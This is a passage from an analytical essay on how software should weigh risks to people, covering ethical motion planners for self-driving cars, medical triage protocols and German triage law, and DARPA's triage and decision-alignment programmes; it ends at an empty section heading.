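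Blame also affects the comparison. If the pedestrian crossed on red and the planner sets *r* at 0.5, only half of the pedestrian's risk counts. The total for braking then falls from 0.14 to 0.08, while the total for swerving barely changes, so braking has a large advantage on total harm.

With a cap of 0.10 per person, the planner would swerve, because braking exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.12. With a cap of 0.05, neither option would be acceptable and the planner would compare only their risks. With a cap of 0.15, both would be acceptable, so comfort and travel time could affect which person the car endangered. The cap therefore has to be very low to keep comfort and travel time from affecting decisions in emergencies.

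UN Regulation 157 sets three conditions for swerving instead of using a score. As Hölzer summarizes them, swerving must be at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, but we can still apply its conditions to this street.

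Swerving probably fails the first condition because it raises the occupant's expected harm from 0.02 to 0.09 and the total from 0.14 to 0.16. It would pass only if "at least as safe" referred to the worst-off person, which is a strained reading. Whether it meets the second condition depends on whether a 10 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist counts as causing a collision. To judge the third, we would need to know who is behind the car in the next lane. The car should therefore brake. Under these conditions, it could swerve if the space beside it were empty and the manoeuvre were no more dangerous for its occupant, but it couldn't endanger the cyclist to protect the pedestrian.

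### What happened in simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. One was a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk, and the other ignored risk. They gave every principle the same weight and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one but put other road users at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

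In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in their risk estimates. The simulation also couldn't test the responsibility term, because the other road users didn't react to the car.

The team planned to test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR, according to a press release from its university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023).

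Later researchers have changed both how the car learns and whose risk it considers. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The ethical version used the first three terms of Geisslinger's cost but left out responsibility. The table shows the average risks when training used the strictest of three risk limits.

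| What the software learned to minimize | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk, only ordinary driving goals | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Its own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish car was much safer for others than the car trained without any measure of risk, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. In one scene with a cyclist ahead and heavy oncoming traffic, the ethical car stayed behind the cyclist, while the car trained only on ordinary goals tried to overtake.

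The gap between the selfish and ethical versions is less certain, because the risk to others varied widely around both averages. Under the loosest limit, the selfish car also faced slightly less risk than the ethical one. Li and Okhrin made the task easier than real driving. They assumed the car detected everyone correctly, and they estimated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths those people actually took, with some random error added.

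Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticize earlier planners for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver didn't see it approach. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each encounter, one from the car's point of view and one that depends on how well the other road user can predict what the car will do.

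Researchers compared three planners in 683 scenarios: an egoistic one that minimized risk to the car, an altruistic one that minimized risk to everyone else, and a collective one that minimized the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car.

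The collective planner also changed how it merged into traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a bigger one, much as a considerate human driver does. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car's movements by hand at low, moderate or high, so the planner still needs a way to estimate it on a real road.

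Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published objection that Geisslinger's ethical principles can conflict. The braking example shows that they can, but this isn't a reason to reject the planner. Any planner that accounts for both total harm and fairness will face such conflicts, and explicit weights at least let outsiders see how the planner resolves them.

### How people spread risk

Most of a car's influence on other people's safety comes long before an emergency. When a car passes a cycle lane, moving left gives the cyclists more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Any position puts someone at some risk. Krügel describes patents from Google and Waymo in which a car compares manoeuvres by their expected cost, including the risk to others, and can give extra weight to pedestrians. The patents show that companies have considered this approach, though not that any car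 drives this way.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked Germans to make such a choice. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The closer the car came to either side, the more likely it was to hit someone there, and any collision would kill everyone involved. A collision was least likely in the middle position. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and completed the survey. Each of them judged one of 29 traffic situations.

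When both neighbouring cars had one passenger, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they moved it towards the car with fewer people, by about two steps for each additional passenger on the other side. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make the deadliest crash less likely. A self-driving car that minimized expected deaths would also move towards the car with fewer people. A small step from the middle adds about as much risk on that side as it removes on the other, but the added risk falls on fewer people.

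Participants made much the same choice when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. To check that people understood this, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 participants to find the safest position for themselves. On average, they put the car almost exactly in the middle.

This willingness is surprising because Bonnefon and colleagues had found that people prefer to buy cars that protect them. But the two studies tested different choices. Accepting a slightly higher chance of a very unlikely crash is much easier than agreeing to die in one, and nobody in the German study had to buy the car. Krügel and Uhl compare taking this risk to entering a burning building to rescue a child, which more people would do if they had a chance of surviving.

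Cyclists got slightly more room than cars with one passenger, but the difference was clear only when the car on the other side carried four or five people. Participants knew that every crash was fatal, so cyclists' frailty can't explain the difference. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve more room because they put other people at less risk.

More than half of those invited failed the comprehension questions, so the results describe people who understood the task rather than Germans in general. The results are still evidence against designing a car only to avoid collisions, without considering how many people each collision would hurt.

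### One crash or a thousand

Thoma's point about the rescue centre, that caution looks different across many cases, also applies to the bus on the bridge. Suppose hitting the bus head-on has a severity of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Squeezing past has an 80 per cent chance of a crash with a severity of 6 and a 20 per cent chance of no crash, so its average severity is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. A driver could reasonably choose the head-on crash to avoid risking the worse one.

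If the same emergency happened 1,000 times, the head-on crashes would have a total severity of 5,000, compared with about 4,800 for squeezing past. The chance that squeezing past would have the higher total is under 1 per cent, but it is about 38 per cent over only ten emergencies. The case for squeezing past also depends on whether the severity scale is right. If a crash with a severity of 6 were much worse than one with a severity of 5, the scale should reflect that before anyone calculates an average.

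This reasoning is an argument against caution about totals, but not against fairness between people. If we treat the harm scores as chances of a severe injury, then over 1,000 repetitions of the street scene, braking would severely injure about 120 pedestrians and 20 occupants. Swerving would severely injure about 10 pedestrians, 90 occupants and 60 cyclists, which is 20 more people in total. Repetition makes these totals predictable, but it doesn't spread the risk among the pedestrians, because a different pedestrian is in the road each time.

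A designer could therefore agree with Thoma and still want to protect the person at most risk. The designer would have to argue that it is unfair to put so much danger on one person, and explain why avoiding that unfairness is worth 20 severe injuries. In this example it is also hard to call swerving fair to the cyclists, who were in no danger until the car turned towards them.

### Should braking be the default?

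Hölzer, who works on automated-driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a car in a crash scenario should brake by default, mainly because the results of swerving are uncertain. A car that swerves may encounter people who react unpredictably or whom its sensors have missed. If it leaves the road, it may also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Swerving is justified only if the car can predict these dangers well enough to show that swerving would reduce harm.

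Hölzer believes German law leads to the same conclusion as Regulation 157. The German act requires a car to avoid and reduce harm, and a manoeuvre with unpredictable results can't reliably do that. He adds that dilemmas will usually arise because someone broke a traffic rule, and questions whether it is right to endanger law-abiding people to save that person. This seems to be his weakest argument, because the danger isn't always someone's fault. The bus on the bridge, for example, may have drifted because its driver had a heart attack.

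The limits of current sensors support him more strongly. Problems can arise at three stages:

- Sensors detect small bodies less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage.
- The data used to train the software may contain too few examples of some groups.
- Engineers may test only average performance, which can hide worse results for people with a particular skin tone or height.

Better data and testing can reduce these problems, but Hölzer doesn't expect them to disappear. Policymakers therefore have to decide how much unequal treatment to accept, even from a car that nobody programmed to treat people differently.

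Failing to detect one person can change the car's decision. If the sensors miss the cyclist in the street scene, the expected harm from swerving appears to be 0.10 instead of 0.16. Swerving then looks better than braking, and the car may steer into the cyclist. Sensors can also miss a pedestrian ahead, but that mistake doesn't put new people in danger if the car stays in its lane.

Small errors matter too, because the totals for braking and swerving differ by only 0.02. If the car had overestimated the cyclist's risk by a factor of two, the true total for swerving would be 0.13, making swerving the better choice. No current system is likely to estimate such risks that precisely in a fraction of a second. When the totals are this close, a fixed default makes more sense than choosing the option with the lower total.

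The best argument against always braking is that a fast-moving car can move aside in less distance than it needs to stop. Goodall notes that at highway speeds it is often more effective to combine braking with swerving, or even to swerve and accelerate. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car travels as it moves aside grows only in proportion to speed. Suppose a car can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared or accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, and must move 2 metres to clear an obstacle. At 50 km/h, it needs about 12 or 13 metres either way. At 110 km/h, it needs 61 metres to stop but only 27 to move aside. These figures leave out reaction time and the time to straighten up, but the difference is large enough that a car forbidden to swerve would hit some obstacles it could easily have missed.

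A default can still allow exceptions. The car could brake unless it has good evidence that the space beside it is empty and that swerving would clearly reduce the danger. It could then steer around a fallen ladder on an open motorway, but not towards the cyclist. The manufacturer should have to show how often the car mistakes an occupied space for an empty one, with separate figures for adults, children and cyclists.

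Braking isn't always neutral, either. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and as Krügel points out, its braking strategy divides the risk between the vehicle ahead and the one behind. Krügel and Uhl are right that "hitting the brakes" doesn't determine how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a row of parked cars, so a car that brakes by default in emergencies still needs a policy on risk for the rest of its journey.

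### From legal wording to code

Software has to calculate harm to follow an instruction to reduce it, while a human driver doesn't. In the street scene, a programmer could claim that braking reduces harm because it lowers the total harm, or that swerving does because it leaves the person at most risk better off. The German act doesn't specify which measure to use.

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair address this problem in a 2025 paper, arguing in the title that regulation "needs to speak to code, not to humans". Hölzer describes the paper as an analysis of the tension between German and European law and how automated cars choose their trajectories. He also cites it for the point that nobody can test whether an algorithm behaves ethically without a precise definition of acceptable behaviour.

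Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are among the more technical regulations, but neither defines risk or safety (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competent and careful human driver. Because risk and safety are undefined, an engineer has to decide which harms to include and whether making one group safer can make up for putting another in greater danger.

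The word "safe" also causes trouble because many people take it to mean free from danger, while engineers use it to mean that the remaining danger is low enough. A car has to accept some risk to pull out into traffic, so it could never be safe in the first sense. Nolte and colleagues warn that a law written with that sense in mind could leave developers unsure what it requires, or even keep the technology off the road.

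Someone therefore has to choose the weights and the cap on risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues left open. They wanted the values to come from a consensus among all road users, but also suggested that countries, or even individual users, might choose different ones. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger took the weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Individual settings are hard to defend, because a passenger who raised the cap would be accepting a danger on behalf of cyclists. A survey avoids that problem, but it can't show that the weights people prefer are fair.

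Regulators also can't write the whole planner into law. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair want rules precise enough to restrain companies' self-interest but loose enough for engineers to find better solutions. Regulators could meet both aims by setting rules for results in standard test scenes. They would publish the probabilities and injuries for each scene and the manoeuvres they accept, and any software that chose an accepted manoeuvre would pass. In the example with the pedestrian, the occupant and the cyclist, officials would have to state openly whether a car may leave the pedestrian with an expected harm of 0.12 to keep the total at 0.14.

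## How does medical triage rank patients, and may software apply its rules?

Medicine has had written rules for choosing between people for decades. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the finals of a robotics contest in November 2026 simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered around asking for help. A handful of medics can't treat 54 people at once, so they sort the casualties, and few people object to this practice.

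Triage rules depend on how much the person sorting patients can find out. A responder at a disaster has about a minute per casualty and no test results. A hospital short of ventilators has blood tests and days of observation, but may already have a patient on every machine.

### Sorting casualties in a minute

Ambulance crews in the United States have used a protocol called START (simple triage and rapid treatment) since the 1980s. The responder goes through the same questions with each casualty and stops at the first answer that decides the category:

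1. Can the person walk? If so, the tag is green (minor), and the person waits.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the responder opens the airway. If breathing starts, the tag is red (immediate). If it doesn't, the tag is black (dead or beyond help).
3. Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, the tag is red.
4. Is there a pulse at the wrist? If not, the tag is red.
5. Can the person follow a simple command, such as squeezing a hand? If not, the tag is red. If so, it is yellow (delayed).

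A responder gives a yellow tag to a man with a broken thigh who breathes 24 times a minute, has a pulse and squeezes the responder's hand. The woman next to him, who breathes 34 times a minute, gets a red tag. The responder never compares the two directly or estimates their chances of survival.

The black tag is the harshest category because it can go to someone who has just stopped breathing, even though a hospital team would try to resuscitate them. At a disaster, other people could die in the time that would take. A newer American protocol, SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment/transport), makes this reasoning explicit by having the responder ask whether a gravely injured person is likely to survive with the resources available. Someone with the same injury might therefore be tagged red on a quiet day but "expectant", meaning expected to die, when supplies run out.

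START overestimates how badly people are hurt. *Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz et al., 2009) compared the tags of 148 train-crash victims with what later happened to them. Crews had given 22 people red tags, but only two turned out to need one. The crews rated 79 people too high and three too low. Rating people too high can delay urgent care, because if there is only one surgeon, the two people who need surgery are in a queue of 22.

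### Points for a ventilator

Intensive-care doctors describe how badly a patient's organs are failing with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). In the original version, the patient gets 0 to 4 points for each of the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, so the total runs from 0 to 24. New York State's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) use the score to decide who gets a ventilator in a severe shortage:

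1. Doctors first exclude patients who would probably die soon even with a ventilator, for example after certain cardiac arrests.
2. A triage officer or committee, separate from the doctors treating the patient, then assigns priority. Patients with a score of 7 or less, or with only one failing organ, come first. Those with 8 to 11 come next, and those above 11 come last. Chance decides between patients with the same priority.
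3. Doctors repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours. A patient who isn't improving enough can lose the ventilator to someone else.

Suppose a patient has very low blood oxygen despite breathing support (3 points), a low platelet count (2), blood pressure that needs a small dose of noradrenaline (3) and slight drowsiness (1), but a healthy liver and kidneys. The total is 9, so this patient has lower priority than anyone with a 7.

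### Three patients, three orders

START mostly ranks people by need, while New York's system ranks them by their chance of survival. A third possibility is to rank them by how many years of life treatment would save. In the following example, which uses made-up figures, three patients arrive together and there is one intensive-care bed.

| | Patient A, aged 74 | Patient B, aged 58 | Patient C, aged 25 |
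|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 45% | 90% | 65% |
| Gain from the bed | 40 points | 30 points | 35 points |
| Years left if the patient survives | 12 | 22 | 55 |
| Years saved on average | 4.8 | 6.6 | 19.3 |

If need means the risk of dying without treatment, the order is A, C, B. The order is B, C, A by chance of survival with treatment and C, B, A by years of life saved, so each rule gives the bed to a different person.

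Ranking by chance of survival saves the fewest lives here. If B gets the bed, 1.25 of the three patients survive on average (0.05 + 0.90 + 0.30), compared with 1.35 if A gets it and 1.30 if C does. B would probably have lived without the bed. The rule reliably saves the most lives only when everyone would die without treatment, because each patient's chance of survival with treatment is then the same as the increase that treatment brings. That is roughly true of people who can't breathe without a ventilator, but much less true of intensive care patients in general. Before programmers turn "chance of survival" into code, someone has to decide whether it means the chance with treatment or the increase due to treatment.

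### How well do the scores predict death?

Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by how often it rates a patient who died as sicker than one who survived. Random guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a score that was always right would get 1.

Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, found a result of 0.68 for SOFA among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Raschke and colleagues (2021) studied 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who were about to go on a ventilator, a situation much closer to the one the allocation rules were written for. The result for SOFA was only 0.59, lower than the 0.66 for age alone. One likely reason is that most of these patients had the same failing organ, the lungs, so their SOFA scores differed less.

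SOFA's errors also differ by race. Ashana and colleagues found that it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. In a simulation of a common allocation scheme, this wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. Part of the error came from creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess the kidneys, and removing it from the score reduced the gap.

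Disability can distort the score in a similar way. The points for the brain come from a coma scale on which a person who doesn't speak loses four of 15 marks. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak therefore gets two SOFA points for a permanent disability unrelated to their pneumonia. In New York's system, those two points could turn a 6 into an 8 and move the patient out of the first group.

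START can make the opposite mistake. A deaf casualty who doesn't hear "squeeze my hand" gets a red tag. This helps that person but delays care for others with red tags. A medic would probably notice and use a gesture instead, but a drone with a loudspeaker might not.

### Age, disability and the years ahead

Some people object that New York's approach ignores how many years of life each patient would gain. The bed would give C about 19 years on average and B fewer than seven. A widely copied model policy from the University of Pittsburgh reflects part of this view. Patients get one to four points based on SOFA, with fewer points meaning higher priority. They get two more points if doctors expect them to die within five years even if the treatment works, or four more if doctors expect them to die within one year.

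The main objection to counting years is that many people have fewer left because of a disability, or because they were poor and had worse healthcare, so they would lose out again. A practical objection is that doctors may guess wrong. Experts told Germany's highest court that professionals often misjudge the lives of people with disabilities, and that unconscious stereotypes can affect treatment decisions.

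One compromise is to count only whether the patient will survive the present illness. This protects people with disabilities and chronic conditions, but it ignores how long patients would live afterward. Suppose two people with pneumonia have the same chance of recovering, but one also has a cancer that will kill them within three months. Under this rule they have equal claims to the last ventilator, even though the one without cancer could live for decades. Many people who oppose counting years in general would still give it to that patient. Counting life expectancy only when it is under about a year would allow this and still ignore most differences in life expectancy, but it would also disadvantage some people with serious disabilities.

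Even the short-term rule doesn't keep age out of the decision. Schuster points out that doctors overwhelmingly regard age and frailty as risk factors for dying in intensive care. It is therefore unclear, he argues, how they should follow a law that tells them to consider survival but forbids considering age. A doctor can judge each patient individually without ever saying exactly how much age mattered, but a programmer has to decide whether to include age in the model.

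If the model uses age, a fit 80-year-old gets a lower priority because other 80-year-olds tend to die. If it leaves age out, it loses a predictor that was better than SOFA in Raschke's study, and more people may die. A reasonable compromise is to replace age with direct measurements of the patient's heart, lungs and muscles, which carry much of the same information but distinguish fit patients from frail ones of the same age. Someone would still need to check the results for each age group, as with crash software.

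### Germany's triage law

Germany has gone furthest in testing these questions in court, and it currently has no federal triage statute for intensive care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained that nothing protected them if hospitals ran out of intensive-care beds. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court agreed and ruled that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to act (*The legislator must take effective measures ensuring that persons with disabilities are protected*, 2021).

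The doctors' associations already rejected discrimination based on disability in their guidelines. The court found the guidelines insufficient because they weren't binding and treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor outlook, which doctors could confuse with disability. It held that the law must ensure that doctors consider only the short-term likelihood of surviving the acute illness.

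The court also held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but that parliament may still set criteria for distributing scarce treatment. Any criterion favours some patients over others, but the two holdings are consistent if a better chance of survival can justify giving one patient a bed without implying that this patient's life is worth more.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarizes its main rules:

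- Doctors could consider only the patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such.
- They couldn't take a bed from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The second rule would have made New York's reassessments illegal whenever they led to a patient losing a ventilator. Section 5c also applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. As Schuster notes, it didn't cover natural disasters, war or terrorist attacks, the situations most triage software is meant for.

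Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German disability council. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, the court declared section 5c void, with two of the eight judges dissenting. It found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The disability council explains that the federal government may legislate to fight a pandemic, but section 5c dealt with a pandemic's consequences.

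The court therefore never decided whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. It rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they hadn't identified specific treatment decisions. The ruling voids section 5c retroactively, but the 2021 duty to protect people with disabilities remains. The court mentioned that the federal parliament could fulfil this duty by regulating the contracts between doctors and patients, or that each of the 16 states could pass its own law.

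In 2022, Berlin's health department told a member of the city's parliament that only the federal government could propose a triage law, as the member recalls in a question printed in the Senat von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025). Two days after the new ruling appeared, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). Without uniform rules, a patient's chance of getting a bed could depend on which state they were in.

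On the doctors' side, an editorial in the Hessisches Ärzteblatt, *Besser spät als nie* (2025), objects more broadly that no law can ever regulate triage, because each decision needs its own careful judgement. Dederer (2021), by contrast, had concluded from the first ruling in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that parliament must set the rules. The editorial overstates its case, since START is a general rule that responders apply in a minute. But anyone who accepts its argument has an even stronger reason to keep software from deciding alone, because a program is a general rule that makes no exceptions. The ruling doesn't help the makers of such software either, because the freedom it protects belongs to doctors.

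### What software does now

DARPA started its Triage Challenge in 2023 because it considered current methods inadequate for mass casualties. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who runs the contest, calls these methods "time consuming and fragile" in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The contest had one competition for robots and drones that find and assess casualties, and another for software that predicts what treatment injured people will need.

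DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the robots' finals, held at a training site in Texas. Teams first took separate tests of how well their machines found casualties, identified the severely injured, described injuries and measured heart and breathing rates from a distance. The best teams then worked with human medics, who treated the people the machines had located and classified. Pamplin's *DARPA Triage Challenge* explains that the medics entered five minutes after the machines and looked at their findings before starting triage.

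In DARPA's official results, a team called DART won three of the four separate tests, but RoboScout from the University of Maryland won the $1.5 million grand prize for the most lives saved with the medics. RoboScout, which used drones and three four-legged Spot robots, had won only the vital signs test.

The scoring also rewarded autonomy for its own sake. A team earned 15 bonus points if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the time. The share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time made up 20 per cent of the score for working with medics. If the main score runs from 0 to 100, the bonus was worth as much as medics treating an extra 75 per cent of the severely injured in time. That may suit a contest meant to encourage autonomous machines, but a hospital choosing equipment should look at each figure separately.

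The contest tested perception more than moral judgement. Actors played casualties with scripted injuries and wore sensors, so the organisers knew the right answers. The organisers didn't ask the machines to choose between two people with equal claims to treatment, a problem DARPA's In the Moment programme studies.

The prediction contest shows how much software still depends on good data. Teams used records of real trauma cases to predict which life-saving treatments a patient would need. Pamplin reports the results from the second year, 2025, as balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of patients who needed a treatment and were identified by the software, and the share who didn't need it and were correctly left out. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows how many of the nine teams passed 70 and 80 per cent.

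| Treatment | Vital signs only: over 70% | Vital signs only: over 80% | Full records: over 70% | Full records: over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Brain and nerve treatment | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Damage-control procedures | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Medics at a disaster have vital signs at best, and for five of the six treatments no team passed 80 per cent with those alone. If 10 of 100 casualties need blood, and the software is right about 80 per cent of those who need it and 80 per cent of those who don't, it finds eight of the ten but also flags 18 people who don't need any. A medic with 26 bags of blood, enough for everyone flagged, might accept these errors, but a medic with only eight bags can't.

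For the 2026 finals, DARPA planned to give the teams more than 8,000 cases, up from 6,061. The teams had to predict treatments hours ahead from the first five minutes of data, then update the predictions over the next 20 minutes as new data arrived. According to DARPA, they also had to adjust recommendations to the resources available. This last task comes closest to rationing, because the software has to recommend a treatment for fewer people when there is less of it. The team Disruptors won the $1 million grand prize.

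Ambulance dispatchers face a similar problem every day. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed the Welsh service that sends intensive-care teams to patients by air and road. Nearly 2,000 emergency calls come in each day, and the service sends a team to about 15 incidents. Usually one clinician and one allocator watch the full list of calls together during 12-hour shifts.

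With so few real cases, false alarms are unavoidable. Software that correctly identified 95 per cent of the 15 and rejected 95 per cent of the rest would flag about 113 calls a day, of which 14 would be real. That is far too many false alarms for sending helicopters automatically, but the software would still be very useful for showing two tired people which calls to read first. Wilson and colleagues likewise conclude that software shows the most promise in the first of the three decision steps they identified. They also mention an earlier dispatch tool that did very well in testing but didn't improve human decisions in use.

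### Why accept ranking here and not on the road?

German law has tried to keep age and disability out of both crash software and intensive care, but the two differ in how they treat a person's chance of survival. A doctor may prefer the patient who is more likely to live, which puts frail people at a disadvantage. A car that minimized injuries would benefit frail people, because it would steer towards the person more likely to survive, as in the example of the pedestrians aged 30 and 75.

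The usual explanation for accepting triage is that a doctor who treats one patient lets another die, while a car that swerves kills someone. German criminal law supports this distinction. Schuster explains that a doctor with two patients and one ventilator has two duties to help but can fulfil only one, so the doctor isn't to blame for failing to do both. Someone who diverts a danger towards a new victim breaks a duty not to harm. This reasoning still holds if software makes the choice, because when a program sends the only ambulance to one patient, the other dies of an injury that the program didn't cause.

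It doesn't hold if the program takes a ventilator away. Schuster warns that a doctor who abruptly ends one patient's intensive care to treat another may be guilty of intentional homicide. The patient on the machine is closer to the person on the pavement, who is safe until someone acts. New York's guidelines instead treat ventilator use as a trial that can end. This approach has some merit, because otherwise whoever arrived first would keep the machine even with almost no chance of recovering. But withdrawing ventilators is a bad place to start automating, because even people disagree about the decision and a patient dies soon after a mistake.

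Another answer is that everyone in a triage queue already needs help. Being last leaves a casualty no worse off than if no medics had come, whereas a car can hit someone who was in no danger. This difference applies equally when software ranks the patients, because it depends on their situation and not on who decides. It also explains why triage seems closest to the case of a car choosing between people already in its path.

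A doctor's professional role is harder to transfer to software. Patients accept a doctor's decision partly because the doctor has trained for years, owes them a duty of care and can lose the right to practise, none of which is true of software. A hospital that installs the software has duties and can be held accountable for the rule and for how well the software applies it, but nobody has looked at the patient and taken responsibility for the decision about them. This matters less for START, which is simple enough for responders with little medical training to apply.

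Triage also leaves time to correct mistakes. A patient tagged yellow can be retagged red ten minutes later, while a crash is over in a second. Software could be better than people at this, since sensors can monitor 54 casualties continuously and a medic can't. But the advantage exists only if the system reassesses patients, which a drone that flies over once and assigns final categories doesn't do.

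Using software weakens review by others most. If two doctors each misjudge one patient in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same patient only once in a hundred. Two copies of the same program make the same mistakes, so neither can catch the other's. A flaw in the program would also affect every hospital that used it. An error like the one Ashana and colleagues found could therefore push thousands of Black patients down the queue, whereas the errors of individual doctors might partly cancel out. A second program with different data would help, as would a doctor who examines the patient before seeing the software's answer. At a disaster, though, there is no time for two doctors, and people accept START without them, so review can't be what makes triage acceptable there.

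The case for letting software rank patients by itself is strongest at a disaster, before enough medics have arrived. Help then often goes first to whoever is nearest or shouts loudest, and a drone applying a published rule could easily do better. The case is weakest in intensive care, where doctors are present and have hours to decide.

Even at a disaster, the black tag needs more caution than the others. A camera may miss someone's breathing under a blanket or behind smoke, and a person it marks as dead may never be checked again. A wrong red tag wastes a medic's time, but the medic discovers the mistake on arrival. Software could therefore move casualties up the queue without human approval. It could also move those who seem not to be breathing to the end of the queue and keep monitoring them, while leaving a person to decide whether they are beyond help.

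## Can software be made to decide as a trusted person would?

A triage protocol like START gives every responder the same questions in the same order. It doesn't cover whether a medic should stay with one casualty or look for others, and experienced medics differ on that choice. DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to build software that makes such choices as a particular trusted person would. This is a version of the "would" standard, but it copies one chosen person instead of people in general.

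Matt Turek, who ran the programme at its start, argued in DARPA's announcement that fixed values wouldn't suit the military, because a commander's intentions change from one situation to the next. The software therefore needs settings that people can adjust.

### From choices to a score

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in someone's choices, such as aversion to risk. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how they measured "volume of life", the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient. The procedure has five steps:

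1. Medics work through short triage scenes called probes, each meant to bring out one attribute. In one probe they see two casualties and choose among five courses of action.
2. Researchers score each choice for the attribute and combine the scores into a profile.
3. Developers set the software to a target profile.
4. A formula compares the software's choices with a medic's profile to give an alignment score.
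5. Medics review a set of decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. They rate how far they trust the decision-maker and whether they would delegate to it.

The profile is a distribution instead of a single number, because the same medic may favour the larger group in one case and the worst-hurt patient in another. To compare two distributions *P* and *Q*, the team uses a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of the two, then

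divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a medic's choices rate low on volume of life 10 per cent of the time, middling 30 per cent and high 60 per cent. A program that splits its choices 20–30–50 has a divergence of 0.016 from the medic, and one that splits them 60–30–10 has a divergence of 0.29. If the alignment score is one minus the divergence, the two programs score 0.98 and 0.71.

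A high score doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular case. Two medics might each favour the larger group in half the probes, but in opposite halves. Their profiles would be identical even though they disagreed on every probe.

The studies also used too few probes. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next. With six probes, a medic with no leaning either way would make at least five choices in the same direction 22 per cent of the time by chance. The team used statistical smoothing to get more out of the few answers, but smoothing can't add information that the answers don't contain.

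### Do medics prefer software like themselves?

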